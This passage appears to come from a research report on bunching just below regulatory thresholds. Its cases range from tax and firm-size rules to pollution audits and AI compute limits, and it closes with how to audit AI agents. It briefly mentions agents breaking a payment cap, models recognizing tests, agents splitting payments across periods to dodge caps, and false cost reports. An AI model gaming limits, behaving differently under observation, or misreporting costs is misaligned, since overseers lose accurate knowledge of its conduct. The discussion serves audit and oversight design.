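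The estimated elasticity depends heavily on this guess. In the earlier example, an excess of 1,079 people implied an elasticity of 0.30 because the curve had 100 people per 1,000 of income. If the true density above the kink was 200, the same excess came from a range half as wide, and the elasticity is about 0.15. If the density was 50, the elasticity is about 0.59. More data from the same year would not settle which density is right.

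Anagol and colleagues defend the assumption that the underlying distribution of ability is smooth, with no bump where the government happened to place its threshold. This is usually reasonable, but a smooth distribution can still rise or fall within the range that matters.

Other researchers replace the fitted curve with real data. Gelber and colleagues repeated their analysis using the same people's earnings at age 61, before most of them could claim a pension, and still found the excess below the limit. They acknowledge that this comparison is also imperfect, because people's earnings change with age and some people stop working.

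Moore offers a third response, showing that bunching can help predict the effect of some tax reforms without the elasticity.

The dispute casts little doubt on whether thresholds cause bunching, because governments sometimes move thresholds and the bunching moves too. When Pakistan suspended its turnover tax in 2008, the excess at a profit of 1.43 percent of turnover fell from 4.44 times the height of the curve to 0.02 times. In 2010 the government doubled the turnover tax, which moved the kink to 2.86 percent, and companies bunched there instead. A fixed bump in the distribution of profits would have stayed at 1.43 percent.

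The share of people who fail to respond to a notch can also be estimated more reliably than an elasticity. The estimate still depends on the fitted curve, but only over a narrow range of incomes, and the argument that nobody should be in that range holds for any elasticity.

### How many people optimize, and whether an AI agent would bunch more

Among taxpayers in Pakistan who would otherwise have landed just above a notch, about 10 percent of wage earners and 14 to 49 percent of the self-employed responded to it. If the others stayed because of inertia, these figures are upper limits on the share who optimized fully, since someone who moves below a notch may still not have chosen the best income available. If some stayed because their choices of income were coarse, they were also choosing the best income available to them.

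The figures apply to an unusual group, since less than 2 percent of working-age Pakistanis were registered for income tax, and those who filed returns were probably more compliant than most. They also describe responses to large notches. The share who respond is probably lower at a kink, where the gain from stopping is much smaller, but nobody can count that share in the same way.

An AI agent could calculate its tax exactly and might be able to adjust its actions in small steps, so we might expect it to bunch more than people do. Some evidence supports this. Kleven and Waseem estimate that bunching would be several times larger without inertia. Anagol and colleagues found that South African businesses with a paid tax adviser bunched more tightly at all three kinks they studied. The advisers seem to have given these businesses finer control over their taxable income, although businesses that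 pay for advice may differ in other ways.

Better understanding can also reduce bunching. If claimants understood the Earnings Test, the excess of claimants just below the limit should largely disappear, with some moving just above it. The South African businesses with advisers were less inclined to treat a kink as a notch. An agent without frictions would follow the real incentives more closely, so it would bunch more only where those incentives favour stopping at the threshold.

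The excess also depends on how strongly taxpayers respond to the incentive. In the earlier example, perfect optimizers would produce an excess of about 177 people at an elasticity of 0.05, compared with 1,079 at 0.30. Taxpayers who stop at a kink have to weigh the income they give up against the effort they save, while an agent under a hard limit has no such trade-off.

Current language-model agents do face frictions, some of them similar to those taxpayers face. Most of the agents that broke the shared 40-dollar cap on customer payments had never looked it up, and the models that forecast their own token use usually underestimated it. Designers could measure how much such frictions matter by giving an agent the same task under several limits, stating the limit in the instructions in some runs and only in a handbook in others. If the agent stops short of the limit or exceeds it because it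 doesn't know what the limit is, its use should follow the limit more closely when the instructions state it.

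## Firms near regulatory thresholds, and firms that stay well below them

Many laws exempt small firms or require less of them, so a firm close to the size limit can gain by staying under it. Like a taxpayer near a threshold, it can make a real change, such as turning away work, or just underreport its size.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties. In the 2000s these included a profit-sharing plan and a works council, which represents staff in dealings with management and has a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data for 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of manufacturers that declared 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

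They estimated the cost of these duties by comparing the number of firms at each size with a power law, a smooth curve that firm sizes follow in many countries. France has too many firms just below 50 employees, too few from 50 to about 58, and fewer than expected at every larger size. The shortage of larger firms suggests that the duties raise the cost of every worker by the same amount as a 2.3 percent tax on wages. Firms also seem to save a fixed amount, slightly less than one worker's annual pay, perhaps because the required reports help them organize their work. For a firm with 59 employees, the net cost is about 14,000 euros a year. These figures depend on an assumption about how quickly returns fall as a firm grows. Other assumptions gave a tax between 0.7 and 5.9 percent.

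If the declared numbers are right, firms just below the threshold gave up growth. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 that still had 47. They also seemed to make up for having fewer workers by investing more per worker and having each worker put in about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650. Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

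The declared headcounts may be wrong, however. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, which show when every employee started and left. When they averaged the number of employees at the end of each quarter, following the tax form's instructions, the spike at 49 disappeared.

They then compared the two counts for the same firms. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent when the true number reached 50. Leaving out one employee became much more common at a true size of 50, leaving out two became more common at 51, and so on, each time bringing the declared number to 49. Careless counting wouldn't produce this pattern, and the pattern doesn't appear among firms that declared too many employees.

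A firm risks little by misreporting its size on the tax form, because the number doesn't affect its tax and inspectors don't rely on it. But it is often the only public figure for the firm's size, so unions and employees use it to judge whether the firm needs a works council. The share of firms that had a works council or had tried to elect one jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the true size passed 50. Employees of firms that under-reported went without a council, while the firms seem to have given up very little, since they grew about as fast afterwards as similar firms that didn't under-report.

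Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much, partly because hours and investment changed too. But under-reporting could also create those changes. If a firm with 51 employees declares 49, dividing its true hours by the declared headcount makes each worker appear to work 4 percent longer. Their better defence is that payroll data gave similar cost estimates, because those estimates depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms rather than on the spike. Even so, the comparison of two counts for the same firm is strong evidence that most of the spike comes from reporting, although some firms may still have held back from hiring.

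### Japanese cars that gained weight

In Japan, weight thresholds in the fuel-economy rules changed the cars themselves. The rules set a target that falls in steps as cars get heavier. Under the schedule that applied until 2009, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre when a car's weight reached 1,520 kilograms. Manufacturers had to meet their targets on average across all the cars they sold, so they could make compliance easier by adding weight to a car slightly below a step. The favourable side of the threshold here is the upper one.

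Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. At 1,520 kilograms they found 3.75 times as many models as a smooth distribution would contain. They estimate that the rules led manufacturers to make about 10 percent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that no car moved up more than one step. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the spikes moved to the new weights.

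To get the easier target, manufacturers accepted the cost of the extra weight. That weight also made their cars burn more fuel, which the rules were supposed to reduce. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight leads to about 100 more deaths over the lifetime of each year's five million new cars, assuming the heavier models sell as well as the others.

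### Charities that avoid a longer form

Until 2008, a US charity with receipts above $100,000 had to file a long information return, Form 990, with the tax authority. Smaller charities could use a shorter form, unless they had assets above $250,000. According to official estimates, the long form took 260 hours, including record-keeping, and the short one took 164.

Marx (2012), in *Regulatory Hurdles and Growth of Charitable Organizations*, found that charities clustered just below $100,000 in receipts. He estimated that the average charity was willing to reduce its reported receipts by $600 to $1,000 to stay there. This is plausible, since staying below the threshold let a charity avoid a form that took 96 hours to complete. That work would cost about $1,250 even at $13 an hour, roughly the lowest wage in a survey of the people who filled in the form.

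Some charities seem to have moved income from one year to another, which costs little. But the threshold also reduced the share of charities that grew past $100,000 for a decade or more, so some gave up income.

More charities were missing above the threshold than were added below it. Marx found that some charities failed to file on time when they first had to provide more information. Counting only the extra charities below the threshold would have missed them. He also found that charities whose receipts had been above $100,000 the year before made no effort to get back under it. The main burden therefore seems to be setting up the necessary accounts, which a charity only has to do once.

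### British businesses below the VAT threshold

A British business has to register for value added tax (VAT) when its annual turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 from 2017 until 2024. Registration brings paperwork and usually raises prices for customers or lowers profits. In 2019–20, according to official figures reproduced in *The VAT cliff edge*, 4,445 construction businesses had a turnover between £84,000 and £85,000, but only 1,425 were in the next £1,000 band.

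The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official economic forecaster, estimated in *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023) that 23,000 businesses gave up £110 million of sales in 2017–18, or about £4,800 each, to stay below the threshold. The OBR expected these figures to reach 44,000 businesses and £350 million by 2025–26, because the threshold was due to stay at £85,000 and inflation makes a limit fixed in pounds stricter each year. City AM's *UK firms deliberately halting growth to dodge VAT* reports that the government raised the threshold to £90,000 in 2024, so the forecast is out of date.

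Tax Policy Associates counted more than 26,000 extra businesses below the threshold in 2018–19. In its examples, some plumbers stay below it by not taking on an apprentice, and some contractors do so by stopping work in February.

Some businesses near the VAT threshold may hide sales instead of limiting them. Costs help distinguish the two, because a business that works as much as before but declares less still has to buy its supplies. *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) found that annual growth in turnover slows by up to 2 percentage points near the threshold, from an average of 7 percent. Growth in costs slows similarly, so the paper concludes that most of the slowdown is probably real. The test isn't perfect, since a business that hides sales might hide some purchases too.

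Pakistan doubled a similar threshold, the turnover at which firms had to register for VAT, from 5 to 10 million rupees. Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, estimate that this raised revenue by about 38 percent at firms that the old threshold had held back. These firms' costs also rose by about 21 percent, which again suggests that they changed more than their reporting.

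### Why some firms stay well within the rules

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2019) that almost half of the British businesses below the VAT threshold register voluntarily. A registered business can reclaim the VAT on its supplies, and its business customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them. In their model, businesses that buy many supplies and sell mainly to other businesses therefore tend to register voluntarily. Those that sell to the public are more likely to bunch below the threshold. Liu, Lockwood and Tam found that the threshold has no effect on the growth of businesses that register voluntarily, so it isn't binding for them.

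Charities behaved similarly. Just under half of those with receipts slightly below $100,000 used the short form. About 17 percent had to use the long form because of their assets, and the remaining third or so chose it. Marx suggests that some chose it to satisfy donors and others because they had filed it before. Nearly 80 percent of charities whose receipts had fallen below the threshold kept using the long form.

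Polluting plants are a closer parallel to an agent with a cost limit, because a permit caps a harmful quantity and reducing that quantity takes money. Even so, many US plants discharge far less than their permits allow. Economists have proposed several reasons:

- **Random discharges.** Equipment fails and inputs vary, so a plant may leave room below its limit, like the factory that faced a fine for excess pollution. If this is the reason, plants with more variable discharges should leave more room.
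- **Joint treatment.** Suppose a plant may release at most 30 milligrams per litre of each of two pollutants, and its treatment process always leaves twice as much of the first as of the second. When the first is at its limit of 30, the second is at 15. The plant looks very cautious to anyone who checks only the second.
- **Penalties.** Fines make an accidental violation more costly, so plants should cut discharges further when regulators enforce the rules more strictly.
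- **Reputation.** Managers may want to please neighbours or customers, or to avoid stricter rules later. Plants that the public watches closely should then have lower discharges.

*Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* (Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, 2006) gives random variation as a reason for low average discharges. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that pulp and paper mills that were usually below their limits cut discharges further when regulators fined other mills.

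If a mill's discharges were steady and far below every limit, a fine for another mill would give it no reason to change. It would have a reason if its discharges varied, or if one of several pollutants were close to its limit. The response to fines therefore fits the explanation that penalties act in combination with random variation in discharges or joint treatment of pollutants. It is weaker evidence about reputation, since a fine might also draw public attention to the whole industry. Plants usually report their own discharges, so false reports could make some of them look cleaner than they are.

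This caution may not last if enforcement weakens. A mill that discharges half its limit because it fears fines could discharge more after inspections stop, even if its permit stays the same.

Banks also usually hold more capital than regulators require. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and banks hold extra because they can't predict their losses or always raise new money quickly. Some of the apparent excess comes from having more than one threshold. Under the international Basel III rules, the basic minimum for the highest-quality capital is 4.5 percent of assets weighted by risk, but a bank that falls below 7 percent faces restrictions on dividends. A bank at 9 percent has twice the minimum but is only 2 percentage points above the level where restrictions begin.

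### Who would have been there anyway

A spike at a threshold doesn't show which firms changed their behaviour. Ito and Sallee found about 389 car models at 1,520 kilograms, where they expected about 104. Roughly a quarter of these models would therefore have had that weight anyway, but the data don't show which ones. A regulator who treated every model at the threshold as an attempt to get around the rules would misjudge them.

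The count also depends on the market used for comparison. Ito and Sallee's expected number is for a market with a single fuel-economy target for all cars, rather than one with no target. Manufacturers might make lighter cars to meet a single target than they would with no target.

Low figures are ambiguous in the same way, since a mill at half its limit may simply have a clean process. As in the robot experiments, we need to see what happens when the limit or its enforcement changes to know whether the limit is the cause. The shift in car weights after Japan changed its weight steps is therefore more convincing evidence than the first spike.

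Official records also cover only what officials chose to collect. Ito and Sallee needed outside estimates of how weight affects fatal crashes, because the fuel-economy data don't measure danger to other people. Askenazy and colleagues needed records of workplace elections to find the missing works councils.

### Chips designed for export limits

The US government has used performance thresholds to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Under its October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence if it reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data transfer with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second.

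A year later the government dropped the transfer limit and tightened the limits on processing. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's performance measure, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but it read its memory faster, which helps when running a trained model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

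Without the threshold, Nvidia would almost certainly have sold faster chips in China, because it was selling them in other countries. It reduced performance on the measures that the rules restricted, but maintained or improved it on others that its customers valued. Whether these chips reduced the risk that worried the government depends on how much Chinese developers needed the performance they lost.

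### Thresholds for training compute

Other rules apply to AI models according to their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. The government has since rescinded the order, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, also sets a threshold of 10²⁶.

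Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using it only as a first filter, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. A threshold based on estimated risk would track danger more closely, but such estimates are unreliable, and developers would have a reason to understate them.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways for a developer to get more capability without crossing a compute threshold:

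| Method | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a finished model further on specialized data | A measurable gain once the extra training reaches about 14% of the original compute |
| Reuse | Train a new model with help from an older one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Expansion | Enlarge an existing model and continue training | 20% to 76% less training compute |
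| More computing per answer | Let the finished model calculate for longer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer |

With reuse, a model that would otherwise need 3 × 10²⁵ operations might need only 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold. With the fourth method, the developer pays for the extra computing every time someone uses the model.

Lawmakers can close some of these gaps by changing which compute counts toward a threshold. The US order was unclear about fine-tuning, but the EU threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, and the California law explicitly includes later fine-tuning. Neither the EU nor the California rule counts the compute a finished model uses to answer users.

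All four methods also have ordinary commercial uses. Companies reuse large models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so a model may end up just below 10²⁵ operations for reasons unrelated to the law.

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, and no known model above 10²⁶. This count can't show whether developers cluster below the EU threshold, because it leaves out the models below it and the EU's obligations for developers didn't begin until August 2025.

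To look for clustering, researchers would need to compare the number of models just below and just above 10²⁵ operations, before and after that date. There are far fewer large models than French firms or Japanese cars, and developers often don't publish their training compute. If outside estimates are off by up to a factor of two, a model that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations could appear anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, which would hide even a sharp spike. Companies' planning documents could be more useful, particularly if they show that someone cut a training run short to stay under the threshold. The European Commission can also change the threshold, and if it does, researchers can check whether any clustering moves with it.

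## Audits: what field evidence shows and how to design them

Counts of firms near a threshold usually rely on what the firms declare. In France, researchers needed payroll records to learn how many people worked at firms that declared 49 employees. Like those records, an audit provides a second measurement. Its value depends on who does it, when, and what happens to those who break the limit.

### When the plant pays its auditor

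The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. Under the usual system, the plant chooses and pays the audit firm, as companies do in most audit markets.

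*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements called back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually soon after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The standard for particulates from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke it, but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

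The auditors reported emissions between 75% and 100% of the standard at 73% of plants, but back-checks found emissions in that range at only 19%, so the auditors must have invented many of their readings. A real cluster in that range could have formed if plants had spent just enough on cleaning their emissions to comply, as a constrained optimizer would, or if officials had set the standard at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

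The fees support this conclusion. Plants paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently saved money by not measuring at all. This may also explain why the back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. An auditor can write down a reading just under the standard without taking a sample, but has to take one to document a very low reading.

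### Four changes to the audit market

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

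| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the standard | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Compliance rate in audits minus rate in back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average audit reading minus back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The changes removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors were not the reason for the drop.

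About six months after the last audits, plants in the changed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the standard rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors had previously found a reading less than 1.5 times the standard, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the standard, it did so in more than 70%.

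Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the changed system received all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

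### When exceeding a limit stops paying

An agent that cares only about its own gain will stay within a limit if

p × F > g

where g is what it gains by exceeding the limit, p is the probability that someone detects the excess, and F is the penalty. Suppose a firm gains 1,000 dollars by exceeding its limit and auditors inspect 5% of firms. If an inspection always reveals the excess, the penalty has to be more than 20,000 dollars. If an inspection reveals it only half the time, p falls to 2.5% and the penalty has to be more than 40,000. If the law caps the penalty at 10,000, auditors must detect at least 10% of cases.

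The condition applies to auditors too. In Gujarat, the researchers estimated that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the highest rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. An auditor who invented every reading and received the lowest rate would have made 8,500 rupees more per audit than one who measured properly and received the highest. The bonus alone can't have been enough to make an auditor who cared only about money measure properly. Auditors may also have feared losing later assignments or their certification, and some may have preferred to report honestly once the fee covered the work.

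Raising p does little if F is small. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, which roughly doubled ordinary government inspections from two to four per plant per year. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that several steps lay between an inspection and any sanction.

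A fine proportional to the gain deters cheating only if the chance of detection is high. Suppose tax evaders who are caught must pay the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. Hiding one dollar of tax then gains a dollar if undetected and loses a dollar if caught, so evasion is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. With a fine of four times the missing tax, the break-even chance is 20%.

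Detection may also become more likely as the hidden amount grows. Suppose the fine equals the missing tax and the chance of detection rises by one percentage point for every 10,000 dollars of tax hidden. The evader's best choice is to hide 250,000 dollars, where the chance of detection is 25%. Beyond that, the added risk to the existing gain outweighs the benefit of hiding more. If the tax authority doubled its monitoring, so that the chance rose twice as fast, the best choice would fall to 125,000 dollars. In this example, better monitoring reduces evasion but doesn't eliminate it.

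A Danish experiment shows how much p can depend on records rather than on auditors' visits. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

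The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the rest. If an employer has already reported a salary, a computer can detect a false return without an audit, so p is close to one. Audits therefore add most where no independent record exists.

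### Staying small to avoid the auditors

In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority oversees firms with annual revenue above 6 million euros. The unit has more auditors per firm, and its auditors are more experienced on average. Tax rates and reporting rules are the same on both sides of the threshold, so it acts as a notch in scrutiny. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms bunch just below it.

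Their working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), estimates that firms near the line reduced their reported revenue by 94,000 euros on average. That average includes many firms that did not respond. Those that did cut their reported revenue by an average of 276,000 to 520,000 euros.

The firms' reported spending suggests that much of this was evasion. If firms had really produced less to stay below the threshold, the more productive firms among them would have needed less material and labour for the same revenue. Materials and labour should then both have been a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it. Labour was a smaller share below it, but materials were a larger one. This pattern is consistent with firms overstating purchases to reduce their tax and paying some wages off the books. Reported taxable profit was about 5% of revenue below the threshold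 and 6% above it, and the difference continued well away from the threshold.

The bunching was strongest among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose customers are mostly other businesses that keep invoices, and weaker among shops, restaurants and hotels. A restaurant paid in cash leaves few records for an extra auditor to examine, so it has less reason to avoid the unit. More auditors and better records therefore work best together.

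Another weakness of the Spanish threshold was that it stayed at 6 million euros from 1995 to 2007 while the economy grew, and the number of private firms in the unit rose from 11,107 to 34,923. The unit's staff did not grow with them, so each firm above the threshold probably faced less scrutiny over time. There are also anecdotal reports that owners divided a business into several legal entities, each below the threshold.

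### Inspections on a published calendar

Air monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when everyone knows the inspection dates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether each county meets national standards for particulates. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal money for roads. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitoring site costs about $41,000 a year if it samples every day and $21,000 if it samples every sixth day. Many sites follow the cheaper schedule, and the EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

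*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution around 1,193 sites that sampled every sixth day was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a small gap similar to that between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

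There was no such gap around sites that took samples every day. When a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution when the monitors were on, rather than moving it to other days.

Some of the response came from local governments, which can issue warnings on high-pollution days asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitoring day, and Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Evidence about factories is less direct. Large pollution gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which tend to have spare capacity and can more easily change when they produce.

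A modest gap between monitored and unmonitored days can matter to a county close to the standard. Suppose a site monitors one day in six and records an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, which is the annual standard. If pollution is 7% higher on the other five days, the true average is about 15.9, and the county is over the standard even though every reading is accurate.

More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that took samples every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and could have been chance, though Zou did find a response at the sites far from a daily monitor. Random sampling dates would be harder to prepare for, but staff collect the filters by hand and need to know the dates in advance, so a local government could still learn the dates from them and warn polluters. Zou therefore favours continuous monitors.

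Continuous monitors don't solve the problem if someone can switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether US monitors stopped working more often on days when local governments expected bad air. They found that one monitor in Jersey City took samples 33% less often on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Data were also missing in Gujarat, where around 30% of eligible plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the results suggest that these plants included some of the dirtiest.

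### When to announce a check

Keeping inspections secret isn't always better. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyses the choice using police patrols and speeding drivers. For example, a 100-mile road might have ten patrols, each able to watch one mile, and speeding might be worth 5 dollars a mile to every driver.

If the patrols hide, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is 10%. With a fine of 100 dollars, the expected fine is 10 dollars a mile, which is more than the 5 dollars a driver gains by speeding. Nobody speeds, so the police should keep their positions secret. With a fine of 40 dollars, the expected fine is only 4 dollars a mile, so everyone speeds on the whole road. The police then do better to announce where they are, because drivers will slow down on the ten watched miles to avoid a certain fine of 40 dollars.

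Secrecy therefore works when p × F is greater than g across the whole road. If it isn't, the police have to concentrate their effort and let drivers know where. Lazear applies the same reasoning to school tests. Students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test will cover, because they won't study if they could be tested on anything. More able students learn more when the test could cover the whole subject.

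The police in the second case can do better still by revealing only the area of their patrols rather than exact positions. If they announce that all ten patrols are somewhere in a particular 75-mile stretch, the chance of meeting one on any given mile there rises to 13.3% and the expected fine to 5.33 dollars, so drivers obey the limit on 75 miles instead of ten. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that periods of unusually intense policing at random times can be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime.

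These models are about deterrence, but an audit often also has to estimate how much harm is happening. Announced checks are bad for estimation. The EPA's calendar lowered pollution on monitoring days, which made those days unrepresentative. An auditor with both aims can announce some checks and choose others at random, but should use only the random ones to estimate overall harm.

### Designing audits for AI agents

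A penalty works differently on a trained agent than on a firm. During training, the program can subtract points when an auditor finds an excess. If an undetected excess earns the agent 2 points and auditors check 5% of attempts, the penalty must be more than 40 points to outweigh the gain on average. But a rare, large penalty is hard to learn from. In the language-model training described earlier, the program compared eight attempts at each task. At a 5% audit rate, auditors would check none of the eight about 66% of the time, and training would then favour the attempts that broke the limit. Checking half of all attempts with a penalty of a little over 4 points gives the same incentive much more reliably.

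An agent usually stops learning after training, so a penalty can affect it only if it reads about the penalty and takes it into account. The people who train and operate it can still respond to fines or lost contracts. For them, g is what the company earns by letting its agents cause more harm than the limit allows. Audits of deployed agents therefore serve mainly to inform and deter these people, who can retrain or withdraw an agent.

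Software can record everything an agent does with its tools, so auditors can choose runs to inspect at random after the runs have finished. This avoids Zou's problem of staff needing to know the audit dates in advance. If 1% of runs break the limit, a random sample of 100 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Someone other than the developer should keep the records, and auditors should treat any gap in them as a reason to look closer.

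Recent models often recognize tests, so good behaviour in a staged check is weaker evidence about an agent's ordinary work than a clean surprise inspection is about a factory. Auditing records of real work avoids part of this problem, because nothing during a run marks it as one that auditors will later inspect.

**Independent auditors.** An employee who audits an agent and gets a bonus for releasing it on time has a conflict of interest similar to that of an auditor paid by the plant being audited. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that an outside body uses to pay the auditors it assigns. A second team should repeat a random sample of the audits. Auditors' pay should depend on how closely their findings match the second team's, not on how many violations they find, because paying per violation would give them a reason to exaggerate.

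The accuracy score in Gujarat averaged the differences between audits and back-checks across pollutants, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel a reading that was too low for another. Scoring each quantity separately would prevent this.

**Other measures.** An auditor who checks only the limited quantity can confirm that an agent met the limit, but not that the harm stayed low. In Spain, the threshold applied to revenue, but the evidence of evasion came from spending on materials and wages. The satellites were useful because local governments had no reason to influence them. For the robot that avoids danger zones, auditors could count broken vases. For an agent with a limit on steps, they could count the requests it makes to other software within each step. Changing some of these measures between audits helps prevent developers from training an agent to do well on a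 fixed list.

**Actual values.** A record of pass or fail would have hidden most of what happened in Gujarat. Compliance barely changed under the new system, but the actual readings showed that pollution fell substantially at the dirtiest plants. They also showed the cluster under the standard, which a pass-or-fail record would miss because readings at 10% and 99% of the standard both pass.

**Totals.** Auditors should add up costs across all the agents that affect the same person or resource, because agents can together exceed a shared cap through payments that are each allowed. They should also add up costs over periods that don't match the official ones. Under a cap of 40 dollars per quarter, an agent could pay a customer 40 dollars on 31 March and another 40 on 1 April. Each quarter complies, but the total for any 90-day period that includes both dates is at least 80 dollars.

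### Testing for too many runs just under the limit

With actual values on record, auditors can look for bunching the way economists do with tax returns. Suppose a customer-service agent may refund at most 100 dollars per run, and an auditor has the records of 1,000 runs. A smooth curve fitted to the other refunds implies about 40 runs between 95 and 100 dollars, but the records contain 70. If the curve is right and the runs are independent, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

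The test needs many runs. With only 100, the same pattern would give an expected count of 4 and an actual count of 7, and chance would produce 7 or more about 11% of the time. An auditor who tests 200 honest agents and flags any result that chance would produce 1% of the time should expect two false alarms. Refunds tend to be round numbers, so the auditor should also check whether they cluster similarly at 50 and 75 dollars.

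A real cluster can still have an innocent explanation, since a constrained optimizer often ends up just under its limit. In the refund example, many customers may have been owed 120 dollars and received the 100 the agent could pay. The designers may also have based the limit on what earlier runs typically cost, in which case the cluster existed before the limit.

Even a test that flags every dishonest agent can be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose 10 out of 100 agents report false costs and all 10 show a cluster, while 36 of the 90 honest agents also show one because they use their full budget. A test that flags clusters would flag 46 agents, of whom only 10, or 22%, are reporting falsely.

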